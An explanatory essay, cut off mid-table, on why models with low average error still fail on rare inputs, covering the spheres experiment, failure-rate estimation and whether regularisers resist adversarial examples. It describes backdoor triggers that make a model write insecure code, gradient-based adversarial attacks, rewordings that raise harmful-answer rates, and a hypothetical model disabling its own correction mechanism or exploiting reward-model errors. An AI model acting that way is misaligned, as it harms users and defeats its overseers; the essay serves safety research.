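# Failures of learned functions on rare inputs, and whether standard regularisation removes them

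## Why low average error leaves room for failures on rare inputs

Machine learning produces a function by fitting it to examples. To build a program that recognises birds, for example, someone collects photographs labelled with the right answers, picks a family of functions with many adjustable numbers (the parameters, or weights), and runs an algorithm that changes the numbers until the outputs mostly match the labels. The result is a learned function, or model. A good model is right nearly all the time but can still go badly wrong on inputs that training seldom or never included. Engineers who want fewer errors usually first try regularisation, the family of ordinary training methods that improve results on unseen data. Whether regularisation helps with the rare failures depends on how that improvement is measured.

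Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, set out the usual definitions. Examples come from some unknown probability distribution over inputs and their correct labels, the training distribution. A classifier h assigns a label to each input, and its true risk is the probability that it gets a random example wrong, P[h(X) ≠ Y]. Nobody can compute that number without knowing the distribution. What one can compute is the share of mistakes on a finite sample, and the share on examples held back from training is the test error. Training itself usually minimises a smoother quantity, the loss, which measures how far an output lies from the right one. (For a language model, which predicts text piece by piece, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next.)

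These definitions assume that future inputs come independently from the same distribution, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call a substantial assumption. Even if it holds, true risk, test error and average loss are all averages over the distribution, so a bound on any of them is an average-case guarantee. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in some stated set and is much harder to get. An input is rare here if the training distribution gives it very low probability, whether it turns up by chance or because someone searched for it. Rare inputs contribute almost nothing to these averages.

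### The standard regularisers

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little towards zero at each training step. In AdamW, which *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes as the default optimiser in many software frameworks, the rule is

new weight = old weight − αλ × old weight − α × (the usual gradient step),

where α is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. In language models it has a second job, which *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) describes as keeping the size of the parameters stable and avoiding numerical trouble.

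*Regularisation in neural networks* (Opperman, Bosman and Malan, 2026) surveys several other methods. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units for each batch of training examples, so that no unit comes to depend on particular others. Early stopping ends training once the error on held-out data stops improving. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training inputs, such as rotated photographs, usually with the same labels. Label smoothing replaces the single correct label with a mixture of that label and a uniform distribution over all K labels. At smoothing rate β, the correct label gets a target of 1 − β + β/K instead of 1, and each wrong label gets β/K. Its purpose is to curb overconfidence, according to *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025).

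Model averaging means averaging several snapshots of a model's weights from late in a training run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes averaging the language model's last six snapshots to get the released base model. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) reports that averaging slightly improves validation scores on every task it covers.

The KL penalty belongs to a later stage of training, in which a language model writes responses, a second learned function (the reward model) scores them, and training pushes the score up. The penalty limits how far the model's output probabilities move from those of a reference model, usually the same model before this stage began. Training maximises

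average reward − β × KL(model ‖ reference),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average over the model's own responses of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. It is zero when the two agree. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it the most popular regulariser of its kind, and says most implementations use it as of 2026.

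Developers of large language models have largely stopped using dropout, as *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) notes even while arguing for one variant. Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, and there is little overfitting when training passes over the data only once. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) found that models trained this way did better without dropout on language modelling, grammar, question answering and natural language inference. Developers still use weight decay, often at a strength of 0.1 copied from a 2020 recipe. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) tested that choice on models trained with many passes over a small body of text, and found that the best value for the largest of them was more than 30 times higher.

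"Best" there meant lowest average loss on held-out text. People choose nearly every setting of this kind by trying several and keeping the one with the best average score. Regularisers do not reliably improve even that score. Opperman and colleagues tested a range of them on ten datasets and found that in many cases they made results worse. Even when tuning does lower the average error, the learned function can still fail on rare inputs.

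### What an average permits

Let e be the model's overall failure rate and let some region of inputs have probability p. Write f for the failure rate inside the region and g for the failure rate outside it. Then

e = p·f + (1 − p)·g.

Since g cannot be negative, p·f is at most e, so f is at most e/p. And f is a rate, so it cannot exceed 1 either:

f ≤ min(1, e/p).

The overall error rate e and the region's probability p alone give no stronger bound, because a model's errors may be concentrated in the region. If e = 0.001 and p = 0.0005, then e/p = 2 and the bound is 1, so a model with 99.9% accuracy may fail on every input in the region. Those failures would account for only half of its errors. To guarantee from the overall error rate alone that the model fails on no more than a tenth of the region, e must be at most 0.00005, which is twenty times lower. For a region with a probability of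 one in a billion, the same guarantee requires an error rate of at most one in ten billion. The argument also applies to any loss that is never negative: if the average loss is L, the average loss inside the region is at most L/p.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, proved a version that doesn't require choosing a region in advance. If a deterministic classifier has average error e, its error rate on the worst-off fraction α of a dataset is exactly min(1, e/α). A classifier with 90% accuracy therefore gets all of its worst 10% wrong. The classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest error on the worst fraction. So if only right and wrong answers count, optimising for the worst fraction instead of the average cannot produce a better deterministic model. Doing better requires extra information about which inputs matter.

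Zhai and colleagues propose getting round this by randomising. If five models are each 90% accurate and their mistakes never overlap, picking one at random for each input cuts the failure rate on the worst tenth of inputs from 1 to 0.2, while average accuracy stays at 90%. This is a real gain if the aim is fairness between users, but less of one if a single failure is already too many, because the same number of errors is spread over more inputs.

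The inequality gives the worst case. If a model's errors are spread evenly, a region with p = 0.0005 has no higher an error rate than any other. Real models often make errors unevenly. In a test in *Fisher-Glass Learning* (Mansouri, 2026), classifiers recognised waterbirds 93.2% of the time against a fresh water background, but only 40.6% of the time when the same birds appeared over land.

### The two spheres

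Nobody can write down the true boundary between photographs of birds and other photographs, so it is hard to tell exactly where an image model is wrong. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using an artificial task with a known answer. The model is given points from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3, and has to classify each point by the sphere it lies on. The correct answer can always be found by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

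An ordinary network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on ten million fresh random points from each sphere. A search for errors then started from a random point and moved it step by step in the direction that raised the loss, rescaling it after each step so that it stayed on its own sphere. Every point the search produced was therefore a legitimate member of its class. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error found was 0.18, whereas the closest pair among 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Such errors are adversarial examples, inputs that someone has chosen by search so that the model gets them wrong, usually near inputs that it gets right.

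A second, simpler network shows what had gone wrong inside. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid,

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

where the z's are the coordinates of the input after a rotation. The classifier is perfect exactly when every α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million examples this network also made no errors on ten million samples from each sphere, and Gilmer and colleagues estimated its true error rate at about 10⁻²⁰. Yet 325 of its 500 α's were outside the permitted range. (The caption to their chart of the α's gives 394, with an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹¹.)

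A boundary can be wrong along most of its axes and still almost never misclassify a point. A random point on the inner sphere spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so each z² is about 1/500 and the sum is close to the average of the α's, in which values that are too high offset values that are too low. Only points with unusually large coordinates along the faulty axes get the wrong label, and they make up a tiny fraction of the sphere. Gilmer and colleagues calculate that in 2,000 dimensions a model could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁴.

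Training on an endless stream of fresh points did give this network a perfect solution, with no adversarial examples. But when ordinary training continued from weights that were already perfect, the average test loss fell while the worst-case loss rose sharply, and within 1,000 steps the search was finding errors again. Early stopping based on average held-out loss would not have halted this run, because that loss was steadily improving.

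The spheres can be classified almost perfectly from a modest amount of data, even against an adversary. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different method that does this using the distances between points, so the failures are not inherent to the task.

Gilmer and colleagues then proved a bound that holds for any model on this task. If the model gets a fraction μ of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

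Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The proof leans on an older theorem of geometry: of all error sets of a given size, the one that keeps furthest away from the average point is a round cap at one pole. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to the equator, and any one coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/√n. So even a cap that covers 1% of the surface has to reach almost down to the equator, where most points are.

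When n = 500, the distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%, and about 0.21 for an error rate of one in a million. Cutting the error rate ten-thousandfold therefore only doubles this limit. Gilmer and colleagues measured networks of three quite different designs and found that all came close to it, so on the spheres the only way to move errors further away is to make them much rarer. Their search found no errors below 100 dimensions, which suggests that the problem disappears in low dimensions, but the search may have missed some.

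It is less clear how much of this applies to real data. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and lies at an average distance of 6.59. A real network with a slightly lower error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3. Geometry alone therefore does not force errors on digits to be that near, and they could be moved farther away without first lowering the error rate. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, studied the same pictures at many resolutions and found that adversarial examples became easier to make as the number of pixels rose. But the images of each class also occupied a far smaller part of the space than proofs of this type assume, and the paper leaves open whether the cause lies in the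 geometry and the data or in the design of the networks. The spheres example shows that a model can have a tiny error rate and a badly wrong boundary, but it doesn't prove that every image or language model does.

### Four ways to reach a rare input

A region's probability p predicts risk well only if inputs arrive by chance. If they do, a service that handles a million requests a day will receive about 500 inputs a day from a region with p = 0.0005, and perhaps one every three thousand years from a region with p = 10⁻¹².

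An attacker searches for inputs on which the function fails, so it hardly matters how rarely those inputs occur by chance, as long as they exist and the search can find them. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains why this search is often easy. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, and an attacker can use the same calculus to compute how the loss changes with each pixel of an image. Slightly changing thousands of pixels in the right directions can then change the answer without a person noticing.

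A failure on rare inputs can also be planted deliberately, so that the person who exploits it doesn't have to search for it. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. For example, someone who can influence the training data might teach a model to write insecure code whenever a certain odd phrase appears in the request. The test set does not contain the phrase, so the test error does not change, but anyone who knows the phrase can cause the failure at will.

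The last route does not require an adversary. Many systems generate candidates and keep those that a learned function rates highest, which can make inputs that are rare among the candidates common among those kept. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model that maximises only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors. Suppose each candidate independently has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being bad, and every bad candidate scores higher than any good one. The highest-scoring of 10,000 candidates is then bad with probability 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is above 99%.

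### Benign and malign failures

In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, distinguished between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, the system meets something it cannot handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically, or do what an outside attacker wants. In a malign failure, the system remains competent but pursues a goal that nobody intended. "Benign" describes the cause of the failure, so a benign failure can still do serious harm, as when a car swerves off a bridge because of an unfamiliar road sign.

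Christiano thought that ruling out benign failures in the worst case was neither necessary nor possible. Malign failures seemed to him more dangerous, because they push consistently towards the wrong goal, but also rarer and perhaps entirely avoidable, partly because they have to use abilities that training has exercised. He admitted that the distinction is not always clear. For example, a system might predict what a person wants and then search all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is only incompetence, but the system will then optimise hard for something the person doesn't want.

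### The 2018 exchange

Later that year Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued about whether machine learning could ever get rid of rare failures. Commenting on a summary of Christiano's research plans, Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains nearly all neural networks, would keep producing functions that mostly match the intended one but depart from it on some inputs that look typical. He called these departures squiggles and cited adversarial examples as evidence.

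Yudkowsky's prediction covered only *competitive* forms of such learning, meaning those that keep up with rival methods, and only squiggles *that a powerful intelligence could find*. He did not expect these forms to be free of such squiggles by the time anyone was trying to build human-level AI with machine learning. He said he was cheering on Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers behind the spheres experiment, to prove him wrong. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes his claim that "You cannot iron out the squiggles just by using more computing power", at least in any amount that could exist. He worried mostly about the system's own search. A powerful optimiser routinely produces unusual inputs, since any plan that achieves a difficult goal looks odd next to a random plan.

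Christiano answered that he didn't really know what "squiggles" meant. He agreed that a model can do badly on data unlike its training data, but said that one then trains it on the new data, including the odd inputs the system itself generates, and repeats. His best guess about adversarial examples was that classifying every small perturbation of an image correctly takes a larger network, and so more data, than classifying most of them correctly. He thought that, given enough capacity and data, adversarial training (searching for inputs on which the model fails and training on them) would probably make the model robust to such perturbations. He asked Yudkowsky whether he wanted to predict the opposite.

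Christiano worried about cases where retraining comes too late because a single failure does permanent harm, such as the model disabling the mechanism meant to correct it. For these cases he wanted a limited worst-case guarantee. The model would have to avoid catastrophic failures, meaning those from which nobody could recover even in the laboratory, but it could keep a wide margin around them and would not need to match the intended function everywhere. He hoped this requirement would be easier to satisfy on all inputs than getting every answer right.

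Another participant doubted that catastrophes are so easy to separate from other errors. If an AI is doing something large, such as helping to prevent a war, the harm may come from many small decisions, each tolerable alone. Voting among several decisions protects against independent errors, but not against correlated ones, because those all go in the same direction.

Experiments could test both positions. Yudkowsky's would be refuted if someone trained a competitive model and strong searches, by people or by other AI systems, repeatedly found no squiggles. Christiano's guess about perturbations would look doubtful if robustness stopped improving while capacity, data and adversarial training all kept growing. A model full of squiggles could still meet Christiano's standard if none of them led to a catastrophe, so the two positions are not exact opposites.

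## Setting a tolerable failure rate and measuring against it

No finite number of tests can show that a failure never happens. Anyone who wants to use a model therefore has to decide how often they can tolerate each kind of failure, and then measure whether the model fails less often than that.

A system that is used N times in some period and fails on each use with probability r will fail about N × r times. If K failures per period are tolerable, r must be at most K/N. For a failure that should not happen even once, we can choose a small acceptable probability δ of at least one failure during the period, and r must then be at most about δ/N.

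The owner of a coding assistant with a billion uses a day might accept 10,000 small bugs a day (r = 10⁻⁵), one deleted customer database a month (about 3 × 10⁻¹¹) and a 1% chance per year of something irreversible (about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴). A few hundred thousand tests are enough to check the first rate. Checking the last by testing alone would take about 10¹⁴ tests without a failure, or about 300 years of the assistant's traffic. No choice of regulariser reduces the number of tests needed, so the owner would need some other protection, such as not letting the assistant delete anything.

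The tolerable failure rate should be set before the training method is chosen, because it determines what evidence would be good enough. Without it, people tend to judge a method by whatever is easy to measure, usually the average score on held-out data. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying control policies, separates the tolerable rate, which expresses how much risk the user accepts, from the confidence level, which covers the uncertainty from having few tests.

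Measuring a failure rate also requires a definition of failure, a judge that can recognise one, and a distribution of inputs. If the judge misses half of all failures, the true rate is double the measured rate, however many tests are run.

### Random testing

Suppose n independent tests, on inputs from the same distribution as real use, produce no failures. If the true rate is r, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

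(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

*Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that had no failures in 604 cases, and gives an upper bound of about 0.5% on its failure rate.

One million tests without a failure give an upper bound of three in a million on the failure rate. At a billion uses a day, that still allows about 3,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests don't establish that. Bringing the bound down to one failure a day would take three billion tests without a failure.

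If some tests fail, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper bound is the failure rate at which the chance of seeing that many failures or fewer is 5%. For n tests, it is about 4.7/n with one failure, 6.3/n with two and 10.5/n with five. Estimating a rate precisely takes more tests than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that estimating a rate of 10⁻⁵ with a standard error of 10⁻⁶ takes about ten million tests.

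Published safety evaluations are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one in which a safety-trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 runs. By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 930.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, which they often aren't. If a million tests come from 1,000 templates and the outcome depends only on the template, they count as 1,000 tests, and the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.0003%. Kim and colleagues found this kind of clustering in arithmetic word problems with interchangeable names and numbers. In one template, about 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7, so a test set without 2/7 would have missed most of them. Signs of correlation include clustered failures and failure rates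 that differ between templates by more than chance would explain. The remedy is to count templates instead of tests, or to use bounds that allow for correlation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives such bounds, with worked cases for nuclear plant protection and self-driving cars.

The rule also assumes that test inputs resemble those in real use. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without designing the rewordings to trick the model being tested. For one request, they estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer with probability 5 × 10⁻¹², but with probability 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the worst rewording, about 300 million times higher. A developer can check for this problem by rewording the test inputs and retesting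 on recent traffic.

Testing a single answer per input can also mislead, because language models usually pick their words partly at random. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. It complied with 1.6% of them when they took its single most likely answer, but when they drew 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74%. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B until they had drawn about 1,000 answers per request, and less safe after that.

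A test with no failures is weak evidence of a low failure rate if the developers adjusted the system until it passed, a possibility that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises. After every fix, they need fresh tests before they can apply the 3/n rule.

### Estimating rates too low to sample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate failure rates so low that no sample of practical size would contain a failure. Wu and Hilton (2024) set up a small version of this problem for ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. A language model is given a random string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the token it scores highest. The task is to estimate how often it will output a particular token.

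Wu and Hilton used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight input distributions, such as random English words or scraps of Python code. They measured the true probabilities of the target outputs, which were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

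Two of their methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from an altered distribution Q in which the target output is more common, and correct for this by giving each success the weight

P(x)/Q(x),

where P is the real distribution. If an input is 1,000 times more common under Q than under P, a success on it counts as one thousandth. One version, ITGIS, uses gradients to work out which tokens raise the target's score at each position, and makes those tokens more likely. It treats positions separately, so it can miss cases where only a combination of tokens matters. The other version, MHIS, takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs that give the target a high score.

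The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't need to find any input that produces the target. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) runs the model on n ordinary inputs and records its activations, the internal numbers it uses to compute the final scores. It splits each record into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part. This gives n² artificial records, over four billion here, and the estimate is the share of them that would produce the target. A simpler baseline fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and uses it to estimate the chance that the gap closes.

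Both importance-sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD, which beat the baseline. The baseline was barely better than giving the same answer every time. ITGIS did better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

This ranking partly depends on the scoring. The methods often returned zero, which Wu and Hilton's loss function penalises infinitely, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, reran the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero on the rarest targets, while QLD's estimates were too high, especially for the rarest. They also tried a new method, which breaks one very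 unlikely event into a chain of likelier steps (six successive one-in-ten steps make one in a million) and searches among activations instead of inputs. It had less bias than QLD and scored better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised equally, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more, QLD scored better because it errs on the high side, so someone checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer it.

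The Alignment Research Center (ARC) remains more interested in activation extrapolation, despite its weaker results. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed to scramble its input beyond recovery. Finding an input with a given hash is practically impossible, but one can estimate the hash's probability by treating the output as random. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a catastrophe that requires 20 internal features to be active at once. If each is active 1% of the time, the estimate is 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. This assumes the features are independent, and if a single cause switches on all 20, the true figure could be as high as 1%. One can look for such errors by applying the method to more common events, whose frequency can be counted directly.

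Importance sampling goes wrong when the altered distribution rarely produces some of the real failures. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. If one of these failures is sampled, it gets an enormous weight and may supply most of the estimate, which is easy to spot, but if none is sampled, nothing in the sample reveals the problem. Reichherzer and colleagues tried two importance-sampling estimators on one coding task. Both missed the same failures, so they agreed with each other even though both estimates were less than 2% of the true rate and their 95% intervals were far from it.

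Several groups applied these ideas to larger models in 2026. Angell and colleagues add a vector to a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then reweight the answers to correct for this. Their method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Kim and colleagues learn which values in a template tend to cause failures and concentrate testing there, which reduced the testing needed by up to a factor of 156. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts effort towards partial answers that look likely to end in failure. The failures in these studies are much more realistic than Wu and Hilton's single tokens, but the rates that researchers can check against direct counts are also much higher than 10⁻⁹.

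### Extrapolating from the observed tail

A test set in which nothing fails may still contain near misses, and their pattern can suggest what a larger set would contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led from Anthropic, start from each query's elicitation probability p, the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour when it answers that query. They convert it to a score

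ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the far tail of such scores follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one query in n should exceed is then

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a,

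and the matching probability is p = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)). (Jones and colleagues print the formula with −b, which is a sign slip.) To take made-up values, let a = −2 and b = −11. Among 1,000 queries, the worst should have an elicitation probability of about 0.04%. Among 100,000, the forecast for the worst is 46%.

They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and for sets of up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one failure overall. For the worst query's probability of producing a specific harmful text, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Some large misses must have pulled up that average, because 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores. But going from 1,000 test queries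 to a billion uses a day would mean extrapolating by six orders of magnitude, and their tests covered at most about three.

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when the forecasting method works. The tail has to be close to a straight line, and the test set has to be large enough to reach the straight part. When both conditions hold, the method tends to overestimate risk slightly, which is the safer error. It can badly underestimate risk when some rare kind of input is much more dangerous than the rest, which puts a break in the tail, and the test set contains no inputs of that kind.

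One such case is a small grid world in which a program has to avoid traps. Dangerous layouts make up about 0.15% of the distribution, so the test set contains 0.15 of them on average and the deployment set about three. The test set therefore contains none about 86% of the time, while the deployment set contains at least one about 95% of the time. In another demonstration, a language model had to keep a password secret. The line predicted that the worst prompt would extract it with a probability of about 35%, but the true figure was about 93%.

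Test data cannot reveal a break that lies entirely beyond it. One can still hold back a larger set, forecast its worst cases from a small part of it, and see whether the forecast holds. One can also refit the line with more or fewer points and check whether the top scores all come from one kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum trained models to have tails that are easier to forecast. The plain version of this training often made failures predictable by making many of them worse, so they had to block any update that would do that.

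None of this covers what happens when the kind of queries changes, which Jones and colleagues did not study. If an attacker adapts to the model, for example, the old queries are a poor guide to how often it will fail.

### Directed search

Directed search looks for a failure by any means, such as gradients, another model that writes prompts, or people paid to break the system. One success proves that the failure exists but doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary use, since the search may have found an input that no user would ever type. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can also miss a common failure because it looks at the wrong kind of input or gets stuck.

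A search that finds no failures is evidence only about what that search can find. One way to check its strength is to plant a known failure in a copy of the model and see whether the search finds it. If a different method, or ten times the effort, soon finds new failures, the earlier result was weak evidence that the model had none. ARC suggests treating the whole search process as a distribution of inputs and estimating the probability that it finds a failure, even when that probability is too small for the search to have found one yet. This may be the more useful number when the model faces an attacker, because what matters then is how much effort it takes to find a failure.

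### Comparing a model before and after a regulariser

Suppose a developer adds weight decay, and accuracy stays at 99.9%. One version of the model may still fail on every input in some rare region while the other fails on none, because an average error rate of e only limits the failure rate in a region of probability p to at most e/p. If the region has a probability of one in a million, that difference changes accuracy by at most 0.0001 percentage points. On a test of 10,000 questions, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 0.03 points, about 300 times as much. Kim and colleagues found that even on a single template, two models with accuracy above 99.9% had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%.

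Reichherzer and colleagues show how hard it can be to compare two models directly. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. In 2,000 runs each, the original and fine-tuned models typically made no mistakes, so 2,000 runs were too few to tell whether the fine-tuning had helped. Confirming that it had helped took a few hundred thousand runs.

Their cheaper method, ALE, exaggerates the difference between the two models in reverse. For each next token, it uses the probabilities

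log p_α = log p_original + α(log p_original − log p_tuned) − constant.

Setting α = −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and α = 0 gives the original. Raising α from −1 to 0 undoes the fine-tuning, and raising it further continues in the same direction until failures become common. At α = 4.5, 124 of 1,024 runs failed. The token probabilities in those failures can also be used to calculate how fast the failure rate changes with α. Extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale back to α = 0 and α = −1 then gives estimates of the failure rates of the two real models. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to about 10⁻⁵. The largest errors were about eight times too low and five times too high.

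The method assumes that the line stays straight, and that reversing the training brings out the failures that matter. A commenter on Pernice and Aranguri's *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, which uses a similar extrapolation, pointed out that if a model might insult someone with either of two words, and the exaggeration makes only one of them more common, the forecast will leave out the other. ALE's tests cover only one model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. If someone trains two models from scratch with different weight decay, the difference between them may not point towards the failure.

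A reasonable procedure for the comparison is this:

1. Before training, write down what counts as a failure, how to judge it, the distribution of inputs and the tolerable rate.
2. Train with and without the regulariser, using several random seeds for each, and change nothing else. If the seeds differ among themselves as much as the two groups do, the regulariser has not shown an effect.
3. Run both versions on the same fresh inputs and report upper bounds even where the count is zero. Set aside inputs on which both fail. If the rates are equal, each remaining failure is as likely to belong to one version as to the other, like a coin toss. Six against none is the smallest difference that reaches the usual 5% significance level. An 80% chance of detecting a halved rate takes about 70 such failures, which at rates of 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁶ means over 4.5 million tests per version.
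4. If that costs too much, use an estimator from the methods above, but first try it on a commoner failure that direct counting can check. Read the failures it produces, to see whether they are of the kinds that occur in real use.
5. Search for failures in both versions with the same effort, starting afresh each time. Inputs that broke the old version show only whether those particular failures have gone.
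6. Compare the new version's upper bound with the tolerable rate. A regulariser that halves the failure rate is not enough if the bound is still a hundred times too high.

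## What weight decay, dropout and similar methods do about adversarial examples

Standard regularisers could protect against adversarial examples as a side effect, and researchers have been testing this since 2013. Their results are easier to interpret if we first work through a linear model, where we can calculate exactly how much damage an attacker can do.

### A linear model

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks the class from the sign of the total:

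score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

Suppose an attacker may change every coordinate by up to h. The worst change moves each coordinate up or down according to the sign of its weight, which shifts the score by

h × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

With 10,000 weights of size 0.01 and h = 0.01, the shift is 1. If the changes have random signs, most of them cancel, and the typical shift is only 0.01. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that neural networks fail for the same reason. Designers make these networks behave almost linearly because that makes them easier to train, so small changes add up.

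An input with a score of 0.8 ends up at −0.2 after the attack, and its class changes. Halving all the weights and the constant cuts the score to 0.4 and the shift to 0.5, so the attack still works. The smallest h that changes the class is

|score| / (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|),

and multiplying the weights and the constant by the same positive number changes neither this ratio nor any classification. Weight decay can therefore make a linear model more robust only by changing the direction of the weights, meaning their sizes relative to each other.

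The new direction isn't necessarily safer. Suppose the label is +1 or −1. One strong coordinate of the input averages 0.5 times the label, and 10,000 faint ones average 0.005 times the label. Each has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Here are three sets of weights that all give an average score of 0.5 in the right direction:

| Weights | Sum of squared weights | Error rate on ordinary inputs | Change per coordinate that cancels the average score |
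|---|---|---|---|
| 1 on the strong coordinate | 1 | about 3 in 10 million | 0.5 |
| 0.01 on each faint coordinate | 1 | about 3 in 10 million | 0.005 |
| 0.5 on the strong one, 0.005 on each faint one | 0.5 | below 1 in a trillion | about 0.01 |

Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights (an L2 penalty), and the weights in the last row have the smallest such sum of any with this average score. They are also the most accurate. But an attacker can defeat them by changing each coordinate by only a tenth of the noise. A penalty on the sum of absolute weights (an L1 penalty) would put all the weight on the strong coordinate, and the attacker would then need a change fifty times larger. L1 works here because it penalises the same sum that determines the attacker's shift.

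### The early experiments

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained linear classifiers on the MNIST digits with three strengths of weight decay. They measured how far, on average, their search had to distort the training images before each model got all of them wrong. (The distortion is the root-mean-square change per pixel, where 0 is black and 1 is white.) With a decay coefficient of 0.0001, the test error was 7.4% and the distortion was 0.062. With a coefficient of 1, the distortion rose to 0.14, but the test error rose to 20%. Weight decay therefore changed the direction of the weights, but the required distortion only about doubled while the test error nearly tripled. Higher accuracy did not bring robustness either, since a small neural network with a test error of 1.64% needed a distortion of only 0.058.

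Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a much cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method. It moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a network of a type called maxout misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. They then tried several measures that people had thought might help:

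| Model | Error on adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| Single maxout network | 89.4% |
| Trained with ε added to or subtracted from each pixel at random | 86.2% |
| Trained with uniform random noise of up to ε | 90.4% |
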